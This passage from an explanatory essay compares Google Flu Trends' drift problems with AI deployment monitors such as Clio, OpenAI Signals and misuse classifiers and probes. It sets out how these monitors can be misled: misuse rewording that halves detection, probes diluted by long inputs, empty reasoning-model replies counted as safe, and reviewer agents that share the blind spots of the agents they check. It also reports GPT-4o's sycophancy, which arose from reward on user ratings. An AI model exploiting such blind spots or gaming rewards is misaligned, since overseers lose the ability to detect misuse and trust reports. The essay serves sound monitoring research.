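| Healthy people search more, flu is normal | 2% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Flu is severe, search habits are unchanged | 6% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Damping halves the false alarm, but it also hides a third of the real epidemic, and a stronger correction would increase both effects. News coverage is heavy in both rows, so measuring it more accurately wouldn't help tell them apart.

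Other methods reduce spikes without counting news stories. *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data* (2022) describes a filter for extreme values followed by a moving average, intended partly for searches driven by public fear. However, a moving average makes a real peak appear late, as Djorno and colleagues point out. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applied ARGO to eight Latin American countries, relies on past flu figures to soften search spikes. The same reliance made ARGO's estimate too low at the start of the 2009 outbreak.

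The next CDC figure usually shows which case applies. Until it arrives, a forecaster could publish both the damped and the undamped estimates, so that officials can see how much the forecast depends on damping.

### How much past data to use

Anyone who refits a model regularly has to decide how far back the data should go. Data from older weeks may reflect habits people no longer have, but a model fitted to only a few weeks depends too much on chance.

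Suppose a forecaster corrects each estimate by subtracting the average error of the last n weeks. For simplicity, assume each reference figure arrives before the next estimate is due. Weekly errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Then a search engine redesign adds one percentage point to every estimate.

| Window, n | Typical error before the redesign | Bias left after four weeks | Weeks until the bias is gone |
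|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 0.34 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 weeks | 0.31 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 104 weeks | 0.30 | 0.96 | 104 |

The best window length depends on how large and frequent the jumps are. If a jump of size J comes every T weeks and the weekly noise is σ, a window of n weeks adds about σ²/n + J²·n/(3T) to the average squared error. This is smallest at n = (σ/J)·√(3T). With weekly noise of 0.3 points and a jump every two years, the best window is about five weeks for one-point jumps and about 18 weeks for 0.3-point jumps.

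A short window seems to have little downside in this example because the forecaster estimates only one number. Each extra coefficient makes the estimates from a short window noisier. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* tested four windows on US data from 2010 to 2013, using a model with several coefficients.

| Window | Median error, past flu levels only | Median error, with GFT added |
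|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| 8 weeks | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 16 weeks | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| 32 weeks | 0.095 | 0.067 |

A four-week window was clearly too short, and extending it beyond eight weeks made little difference. In the study, adding GFT reduced MAE most with the four-week window, where the model without GFT performed worst.

ARGO needs a longer window, 104 weeks, because it has so many coefficients. *Forecasting influenza in Hong Kong with Google search queries* used the same length, on the grounds that two full years cover the seasonal pattern without requiring public health practice to stay the same for too long. Each of ARGO's 104 weeks needs the 52 weeks before it as inputs, so the full model needs three years of reference data, which rules it out for a new disease. For COVID-19 deaths, Ma and colleagues fitted their national model to just 56 days of data.

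### When to rebuild the model

Weekly refitting changes the model's weights but not its search terms or form. A forecaster may eventually have to build a new model, which requires money and staff time. An alarm from a monitor can prompt the forecaster to consider rebuilding, but it doesn't show whether a new model would be worth the expense.

Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare three options. The owner can keep the model as it is, correct its output using a small sample of new reference data, or refit it from scratch. All three have to fit the same budget, so money spent on refitting leaves less for collecting data. For each option, the method estimates the mean squared error (MSE) in the quantity the owner wants to know, and scores it as

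U = −(expected MSE) − (λ/2)·(variance from sampling) − (θ/2)·(variance from not knowing how far the model has drifted)

The owner picks the option with the highest score, where λ measures their dislike of ordinary sampling risk and θ their dislike of uncertainty about the drift. Suppose correcting the output has an expected MSE of 0.25, a sampling variance of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04 from uncertainty about the drift. Refitting has an expected MSE of 0.30, a sampling variance of 0.02 and no uncertainty about the drift. An owner who cares only about expected error corrects the output, but a more cautious owner with λ = 2 and θ = 4 refits, because the scores are −0.34 for correcting and −0.32 for refitting.

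Few people could state their own values of λ and θ. Hoffman and colleagues suggest setting them so that the method recommends a change less than 5% of the time just after training, when there should be almost no drift.

They tried the method on electricity demand in New South Wales, whose grid was joined to neighbouring Victoria's in 1997. Its recommendation was to correct the model before the merger and refit it afterwards, even though refitting took $4,000 of a $4,800 budget. For an imaginary data centre with a monthly bill of $33.3 million, the errors came to about $1.26 million with the old model, $0.84 million with the corrected model and $0.41 million with the refitted model.

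For GFT, Hoffman and colleagues examined the region that includes New York, using only the data available at each date. In 2008, keeping the model was better than refitting it under nearly every combination of λ and θ. In 2009, the combinations were evenly split between refitting and correcting the model, and by 2011 refitting was the better choice under almost all of them. The researchers conclude that Google should have refitted the model in 2008 or 2009, and certainly before 2011.

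Google replaced the model in September 2009, so the 2011 result is mainly evidence that the replacement had also gone out of date. The costs in the analysis are guesses, because Google never published any. The method also assumes that a refitted model will be as accurate as the original was when new. That is doubtful, because Google's retraining experiment removed less than half of the error in the worst week of 2012–13. The case for acting before 2011 seems sound, but refitting the same design might not have been enough.

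### If the reference data stop

All these repairs need new reference data. If a health agency closed its clinic network to save money because a search-based model had matched the clinic figures for several years, it would lose the data that kept the model accurate.

Without new CDC figures, the error in rescaled GFT could grow quickly. For the week of 20 January 2013, the formula gives 4.20% if the forecaster has the CDC's figure for the week before, close to the CDC's own figure of 4.22%. If the CDC's last figure had been for the week of 23 December, and the forecaster had used each week's estimate in place of the missing figure, the estimate four weeks later would have been 6.84%, or 62% too high.

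## How AI models are used to monitor their own deployment

A company that runs a chatbot holds whole conversations, which are a richer record than a search log. To get a usage signal from them, the company has to sort them into categories and count them. The larger services receive millions of messages a day, many of them private, so developers use AI models for most of the sorting. A system like this, which tracks how people use a released model and how the model behaves, is called a *deployment monitor*.

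One well-documented example is Clio, a tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in December 2024. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) compares the tool to Google Trends. Both show analysts totals instead of individual records, but Google Trends counts searches that contain chosen words, while Clio's counts also depend on how a model interprets each conversation.

### How Clio sorts conversations

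Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps.

1. Clio records several attributes of each conversation. A program counts some of them directly, such as the number of turns. A Claude model writes others, such as a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted.
2. A separate model converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then puts summaries with similar numbers into the same group. There may be thousands of groups.
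3. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for it.
4. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top.
5. Analysts browse the hierarchy and can compare groups by language, growth or other attributes.

One person in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, asked for a caption for a video about marketing small businesses. Clio put this request in a group about social media captions, which was part of a larger group about social media content, which was in turn part of one about digital marketing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that sorting 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

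To protect privacy, Claude leaves personal details out of the summaries, and Clio discards any group below a minimum number of users or conversations. Anthropic switches off this minimum for safety investigations, in which a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts.

In one such investigation, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff examined the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio before the 2024 US elections and after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, to look for misuse it had not foreseen. Clio seems well suited to this work because it only has to supply leads that people can check. Estimating how common misuse is would require much more accurate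 labels.

### A model's score as the truth

Anthropic also uses separate safety classifiers to flag conversations that may break its rules. To find the classifiers' mistakes, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each group of conversations, they compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation between the two across groups was 0.71.

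They then looked at the groups where the two disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for advice on their résumés, possibly because a résumé is full of personal information and the rules forbid using Claude to track people. They also flagged harmless programming questions about network security and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons and Dragons. On the other side, they often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. In a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged only 60% of conversations. (A missed flag doesn't mean that the user got what they asked for, since Claude may have refused.)

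Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's score as correct for this comparison. That is reasonable for finding groups to examine more closely, because a person can easily see that résumé advice is harmless. But it can't establish how often the classifiers are wrong, because Claude also makes mistakes, and the measured error rate depends on whether the classifiers make the same ones.

Suppose that 100 conversations are truly harmful, that the classifiers flag 60 of them, and that Claude recognises 70. The table ignores harmless conversations.

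| | Recognised by Claude among the 60 flagged | Recognised by Claude among the 40 missed | Share the classifiers seem to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's mistakes are unrelated to theirs | 42 | 28 | 42/70 = 60% |
| Claude tends to miss the same conversations | 56 | 14 | 56/70 = 80% |

In the second row, the classifiers look much better than they are, and nothing in the data would reveal this. Automated systems could easily make the same mistakes, because they all find it hard to recognise harm that a user hides behind slang or spreads over several conversations.

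The correlation of 0.71 compares group averages, so mistakes in opposite directions within a group can cancel out. Like the correlations for Google Flu Trends, it also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

### How Anthropic tested Clio

The researchers checked Claude's scores against human judgement by reviewing 200 conversations by hand, half chosen at random and half from those that Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged. The rank correlation between the human scores and Claude's was 0.84, which is high, but a rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their level.

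The choice of conversations matters more. Including so many flagged ones made the sample more varied than ordinary traffic, which tends to raise a correlation. It also left little chance of testing Claude on harm that the safety tools had missed, because such harm could appear only in the random half. If one unflagged conversation in 500 were harmful, there would be an 82% chance that a random 100 of them would include no harmful ones.

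The same review found that 96% of Claude's summaries were accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones described long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. A count based on these summaries would therefore slightly overstate harmful use. In a larger review of 5,904 conversations that Clio had grouped, about 3% did not clearly belong in their group.

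Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole process on conversations that Claude had written on topics they chose. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations to the right one of 20 categories, with accuracy above 92% in each of 15 languages. On 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material, and part to overlap between the categories. Text that a model writes to fit a category is probably easier for a related model to sort than text that people type, so accuracy on real conversations may be lower.

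Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot prove the absence of a behaviour, because it may miss harmful conversations by accident or because someone disguised them. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't determine a user's intentions or what they did after the conversation. In 2024, Anthropic did not automatically ban or restrict any account based on Clio's groups alone.

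### Usage reports since Clio

Anthropic has since published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The January report (Anthropic, 2026) added measures of how complex each task was, how much freedom Claude had, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the task was for work, study or personal use. Anthropic produced these measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. If the report measured success in the same way, that finding depends on Claude's judgement of its own work. If Claude missed a mistake while answering, it might also miss it when judging the answer.

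According to Anthropic's June report (2026), chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI because so many sessions were long tasks that Claude carried out on its own. The company began sampling conversations continuously instead of for seven days at a time. It also introduced a classifier that sorts what each conversation produced into more than 30 categories, such as explanations, documents and apps.

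Some of the June results can be used to check the labels without relying on a model. Conversations the classifier labelled as being about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they fell sharply on 16 April. Requests for recipes peaked at 6 p.m. The topic labels therefore rise and fall when one would expect, but this shows little about whether the share of conversations given each label is right, and nothing about harder judgements such as how much freedom Claude had.

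Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 of them to samples of their own sessions. These users thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggested. One reason may be that the survey mostly reached people who use AI a lot. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. A more direct test of Claude's labels would be to have such users label some of their own sessions and compare the results.

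An Anthropic study released in November shows why usage counts need this kind of supplement even if every label is right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions. But scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. People may bring Claude the tasks it is good at.

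OpenAI publishes similar figures for ChatGPT in a series called Signals. In the notes to the first release, OpenAI says that a language model sorts the messages and no human reads them. It calls the results "inferred behavioral categories" and publishes the model's instructions. The instructions for deciding whether a message is work-related include one example of each kind, a request to rewrite a complaint to a personnel department and a question about whether ice reduces pimples. Outsiders can therefore see what a category means, which they couldn't do with Google Flu Trends because its queries were secret.

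The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Signals data is based on a million ChatGPT messages a month, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). In September 2026, 32.2% of messages were for work. Writing made up 21.4%, compared with 34.1% in July 2024. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help is down to 4.6%. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, its coding tool, and OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use.

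The published instructions don't make the figures reproducible. OpenAI and Harvard researchers used the same instructions in a 2025 study of ChatGPT and got quite different results for messages that seek information.

| Share of messages seeking information | July 2024 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 14% | 24% | +10 points |
| Signals, October 2026 version | 16.7% | 18.3% | +1.6 points |

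Search Engine Journal found no explanation from OpenAI for the difference. The study took one message from each conversation, which gives short conversations more weight than Signals does. If people mostly look things up in short conversations, this would raise the study's figure, but in July 2024 it was lower. Sampling is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation unless conversations also changed in length during the year. Different models may also have applied the instructions, and a newer model may apply the same wording differently. The two series would have led to different conclusions about whether ChatGPT was replacing search engines.

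Human checks on OpenAI's labels have been small. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post criticising the 2025 study, points out that the researchers tested their classifiers on only 149 conversations from WildChat, and that the human annotators often disagreed. With 149 conversations, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. WildChat may also not be representative of ChatGPT use. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, they found unusually many requests to write prompts for an image generator.

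### Which claims depend on model-made labels

Not everything in these reports comes from a model's judgement. The table shows where some of the main figures come from.

| Claim | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| Writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of ChatGPT messages | A model's labels |
| 32.2% of ChatGPT messages were for work | A model's labels |
| The share of ChatGPT messages from each age group | Ages that users gave |
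| 93% of Claude conversations produced something such as a document or an explanation | A model's labels |
| A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in Claude's chat products, but one prompt in its coding tool | A count of messages, in conversations that a model had picked out |
| 57% of surveyed Claude users felt AI had made their skills more valuable | Survey answers |

The formula for flu searches, S = p·a + (1 − p)·b, also describes how labelling mistakes affect S, the reported share of work messages. Here p is the true share, a is the proportion of work messages that the model recognises, and b is the proportion of other messages that it wrongly labels as work. If a were 90% and b were 10%, the reported 32.2% would correspond to a true share of about 28%, a difference that would hardly matter for most purposes.

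Classifier errors matter a great deal when the events being counted are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier recognises 90% of harmful conversations but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 1.09% of all conversations, about eleven times the true rate, and 92% of its flags will be wrong. A developer who knew both of the classifier's rates could correct the figure. But those rates could change if people began to use the model differently, so the developer would need people to read and label new conversations.

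### Standards, drift and human checks

Reference data of this kind are scarce, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in its March 2026 report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report drew on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 with government, industry and academic experts.

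Participants said that monitoring lacked standards, and some were unsure what to measure. They also wanted agreed thresholds for how far a system's performance may depart from its original level before someone has to act. Without a common standard, each developer chooses its own categories, samples and tests, which makes it hard to compare OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's.

Rao and colleagues list drift detection and the shortage of reliable data for checking a model's output as separate barriers. One paper they cite describes correct labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become out of date, and what happens to drift measurements when a developer quickly changes the system in response to its monitor's findings. The number of flags could fall after such a change either because the fix worked or because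 the monitor broke.

The report leaves open how to combine automated monitoring with human checks. People are expensive and can't keep up with the volume of conversations, but if a model is used as a judge, someone has to check its judgments. Some participants also said that Goodhart's law makes it hard to choose what to measure.

The report collects what practitioners say and tests no monitor itself, so it doesn't show how often monitors fail. Its literature search also ended in June 2025, before the 2026 usage reports came out. (NIST had a similar problem of its own. It asked three language models to suggest categories for the first papers it collected, but its staff revised the list, and two human reviewers sorted the workshop statements.)

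Reviewers can estimate how many flags are wrong with fairly little reading, but to estimate how much harm a classifier misses, they have to read conversations it did not flag. In the example above, about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so reviewers would have to read roughly 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. Examining the groups on which a classifier and a second model disagree, as Tamkin and colleagues did, finds mistakes with far less reading but misses those the two systems share.

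## How a change in use could mislead an AI deployment monitor

Suppose that a developer uses a classifier to estimate what share of conversations with its chatbot are misuse. The true share, *p*, is 0.1%. The classifier flags 80% of misuse (*a*) and, by mistake, 0.5% of everything else (*b*). The formula for flu searches gives the share of conversations it flags:

S = p·a + (1 − p)·b = 0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.58%

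About 86% of these flags are mistakes. A developer who knows *a* and *b* can still invert the formula to recover the true rate of 0.1%.

The table applies this calibration after each of three changes. In the first, a new feature attracts harmless security work that looks like hacking, and false flags double. In the second, people who misuse the chatbot start to word their requests differently, and the classifier detects only half as many of those requests. In the third, half of the misuse actually stops.

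| Situation | True misuse | a | b | Flagged | Estimate from old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 0.10% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.580% | 0.10% |
| Harmless security work arrives | 0.10% | 80% | 1.0% | 1.079% | 0.73% |
| Wording changes | 0.10% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.540% | 0.05% |
| Half of the misuse stops | 0.05% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.540% | 0.05% |

The estimate of misuse is seven times too high after the security work arrives. After the wording changes, it is half the true figure, and the developer sees as many flags as it would if misuse had halved.

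If the false-flag rate rises by just 0.1 percentage points, the estimated misuse rate rises by about 0.13 points, which is more than the true misuse rate.

### What could change the two rates

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a real version of the security example. Automated classifiers monitor the company's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to a less capable model. OpenAI warns that the classifiers may mistake legitimate security work for misuse and says it is still calibrating them. It expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gives no error rates.

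In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested several ways of spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. Used as a classifier, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. If such questions grew from nothing to 5% of traffic, the overall false-flag rate would rise from 0.3% to about 1%. Everyday security requests are probably easier to recognise as harmless than these test questions, so it might take more of them to have the same effect.

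New users can have a similar effect without any new feature. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology. With a classifier that broad, biology students arriving at the start of a university term could look like a surge of interest in biological weapons.

A model update can stop a monitor that reads the model's internal state from working. Kramár's team worked mainly on such monitors, called *probes*, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But a new version of the model may represent the same request differently. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that disturbing a model's representations by only 2% made toxicity classifiers little better than guessing, while their confidence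 stayed high. The disturbances were artificial, so the result doesn't show how much a typical update changes the representations.

Monitoring can also fail when a developer replaces an older monitor with a reasoning model but keeps the same limit on output length. Reasoning models produce hidden working before they give a score, and a tight limit can cut them off before they reach it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that with a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), three such models returned no valid score for any of 100 inputs. If the surrounding software counts an empty reply as "safe", reported misuse drops to zero.

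When AI agents take over work from human users, they may send much longer inputs, such as whole codebases. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and then tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set.

| Probe's method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless requests flagged | Long harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
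| Average score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest score of any token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long input gives a probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. The last method, which the team designed for this purpose, handles both problems well, and the findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The researchers made the long prompts artificially, by adding code to short requests. Even so, if half of all misuse moved to long sessions, a developer using the attention probe would detect about 51% of misuse, down from 90%.

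Agents also change what a count of flags means. A person might complete a task in one conversation, while an agent might make 20 separate calls to the model. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless calls, and its mistakes are independent, 9.5% of harmless 20-call tasks will contain at least one false flag. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent within a task, so the real figure would be lower, but flags per task could still rise several-fold while flags per call stayed the same.

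A change in use can remove a signal altogether. Until April 2026, people who used OpenAI's coding agent in its default mode had to approve many of its actions themselves, so a monitor could have used their refusal rate to measure how often the agent overstepped. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option that gives these decisions to a second agent, which removes that signal for anyone who turns it on.

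Enforcement changes which users remain and can therefore change a monitor's average detection rate. Suppose that half of all misuse is obvious and detected 95% of the time, and half is subtle and detected 65% of the time, for an average of 80%. If bans remove four fifths of the obvious misuse and none of the subtle misuse, the average falls to 70%. True misuse has fallen by 40%, but a developer who still assumes an 80% detection rate would estimate a fall of 48%, slightly overstating the effect of the bans.

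Harmless users also respond to enforcement. OpenAI lets security professionals verify their identity to regain access to the more capable model. Suppose that a developer stopped monitoring these verified professionals, and the false-flag rate among everyone else fell from 0.5% to 0.35%. The old calibration would then put misuse at −0.09%, which is impossible, so the developer could tell that something was wrong. If the false-flag rate fell only to 0.45%, the estimate would be a believable 0.04%, and the error would be harder to notice.

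### Changing the product and the monitor together

Engineers redesigned Google Search without trying to change the flu estimates. An AI developer controls both the product and the monitor, and often changes them within days of each other.

The effects of several changes can be hard to separate when they happen close together, as they did at Anthropic in summer 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June, after the US government restricted foreigners' access to it. Access returned on 1 July with a retrained cybersecurity classifier. The classifier blocked a recently reported way round the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. For the first week, many subscriptions included the model for up to half of their weekly usage limit. After 7 July,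 subscribers needed usage credits, which probably changed who used the model and for what.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) then announced a rewritten biology classifier on 7 August. With the new classifier, the system passed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model in the company's tests. Even if users had asked the same questions all summer, a chart of blocked requests would have made cybersecurity misuse appear to rise in July and biological misuse appear to fall sharply in August.

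Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because letting a dangerous one through would be much worse than annoying a user. This is sensible for blocking, but it makes the raw number of blocked requests a poor measure of how many people have bad intentions. Anthropic doesn't present these counts as estimates of misuse.

Developers also tend to change a monitor when misuse may be changing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives "as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats". If a new threat appears in the same week as a broader classifier, both increase the number of flags, and analysts can't tell from the count alone how much of the rise each caused.

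One advantage of controlling both the product and the monitor is that the developer knows the date of every change and can withhold a feature or keep an old classifier running for comparison. Outside researchers could do neither with Google Flu Trends.

### A monitor that shares the model's mistakes

Many monitors use the same model as the system they watch, or a closely related one, so both can make the same mistakes. This might be true of Claude and Anthropic's classifiers. Approval from the reviewing agent that Trębacz and colleagues describe may therefore be weak evidence that another agent's action is safe.

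In a made-up example, agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are unsafe. The reviewer rejected 90% of the unsafe actions that people wrote to test it, so the developer would expect about 100 of the 1,000 to get through. But an agent that is trying to behave well proposes only actions it has judged acceptable. The 1,000 unsafe actions are therefore cases in which the agent's judgement failed, and a reviewer with similar judgement might reject only 40% of them, letting 600 through.

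The developer would also underestimate how many unsafe actions the agents had proposed. Dividing the 400 correct rejections by the assumed detection rate of 90% would give an estimate of 444, less than half the true number.

A reviewer may do better than this because it has different instructions and no task of its own to finish, and because spotting a bad action may be easier than avoiding one in the middle of a long job. A reviewer from another developer might share fewer blind spots with the agent, though models trained on much the same text may still have some in common. People can measure the overlap only by reading some of the actions that both agents accepted.

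An update can shift the judgements of the chatbot and the monitor together. Suppose a developer moves both to a new base model that is more permissive about some category of request. The chatbot refuses fewer of these requests and the monitor flags fewer of them. Agreement between the two stays high and flags fall, just as would happen if people's behaviour had improved.

### Evidence from changing prompts

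People's prompts change enough to affect a model's performance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) introduced LENS, a test that simulates releasing a model into changing conditions, in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used English prompts sent between April 2023 and May 2024 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

They trained each of three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of these prompts and the replies that OpenAI's models had given, producing 81 trained models. Each one then answered prompts from a later period, another group of users or another region, in 192 combinations. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the same base model trained on prompts that matched the test, and judged which was better.

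The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the share of these head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a 73% fall in performance.

| Test prompts came from | Lost | Won | Similarity to training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| Another group of users | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Another region | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and random samples from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.96 to each other. The user groups differed in when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

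The effect of time was small. With this many ties, two equally good models would each have lost about 41% of the comparisons, so losing 44% is only slightly worse. The opponent had also trained on the earlier months, which probably reduced the difference.

The results for user groups and regions are far more lopsided, which is surprising because the models differed only in whose prompts they had learned from. It would be good to repeat them with human judges. Some of the regional difference may come from language, since one of the paper's examples from Paris is in French even though the researchers had restricted the data to English.

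The similarity scores are also poor predictors of how much a mismatch harms a model's performance. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet models mismatched by user group lost about twice as often as models mismatched by period.

LENS tested small question-answering models in a simulated release. None was a live product or a monitor, and losing a comparison of answers is different from failing to detect misuse. But the evidence about prompts is still relevant to monitors. Later prompts tended to be longer and more elaborate, and heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly. A misuse classifier calibrated on the early prompts would have received different text a year later, but the study provides no way to estimate how much the classifier's error rates would have changed.

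### Tests of monitors, and the lack of live cases

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) comes closer, because it tests language models that look for misbehaviour by other models. Training a monitor on examples greatly improved its detection of the same kinds of misbehaviour, but its detection of kinds it had not seen stayed weak or got worse. This was especially true of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B to check whether the first model had been too small, and found the same pattern.

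Leong tested whether an alarm could reveal a change by comparing the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample. The alarm caught 87% of the artificial shifts, and with the smaller window it took about 40 inputs on average. But most of the shifted streams replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a far bigger change than a developer would normally see. Leong notes that the test checked only whether the alarm detected a change in scores, not whether the classifier had become less accurate. On varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless the alarm had been recalibrated on such traffic.

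All of these are experiments. No published case appears to show a live deployment monitor giving a wrong estimate of misuse because people had started to use the model differently. Anthropic's classifiers did produce many false flags in 2026, but the company had chosen broad settings and knew that false flags would result.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that monitors are working. Developers publish few error rates, and Leong points out that a classifier gives no error message when its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, so the drop goes unnoticed until someone checks its decisions. Google Flu Trends' failure became public because the CDC published independent flu figures every week, but nobody publishes comparable figures for chatbot misuse.

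### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The clearest failure of an AI usage signal in deployment concerns quality rather than misuse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how this happened.

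OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a response more likely if it scores well on reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal could reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy, although each change had looked good separately.

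Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the update. It also did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and finished the release on 25 April. Within two days staff saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions late on the Sunday. On the Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

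OpenAI trained the model on the ratings, which made it better at earning a thumbs-up whether or not the answer was good. The ratings could therefore become misleading without users changing their habits. This is much closer to Goodhart's law than to a news story that makes healthy people search for flu. In the notation used for flu, if *p* is the share of answers that serve the user well, training raised *b*, the rate at which users approved bad answers.

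The comparison between users couldn't reveal this, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. It measured which model people preferred, probably correctly.

A change in use made ChatGPT's sycophancy more harmful. OpenAI writes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in such advice than in help with a spreadsheet formula. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the user figures look good.

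### Checking a random sample by hand

The most useful safeguard is to have people read a random sample of conversations, including ones the classifier did not flag. For the original example, the table gives the average number of misuse cases reviewers would find by reading 500 flagged and 25,000 unflagged conversations.

| Situation | Misuse in 500 flagged | Misuse in 25,000 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
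| As calibrated | 69 | 5 |
| False flags double | 37 | 5 |
| Detection halves | 37 | 15 |
| Half of the misuse stops | 37 | 2 or 3 |

The 500 flagged conversations show that the old calibration no longer holds, since a fall from 69 to 37 is far larger than chance would explain. But all three changes produce the same 37, so this sample can't show which one occurred. The total number of flags distinguishes the doubling of false flags from the other two changes, because only then is it about twice as high. Only the unflagged conversations can show whether misuse has fallen or the classifier has stopped detecting it.

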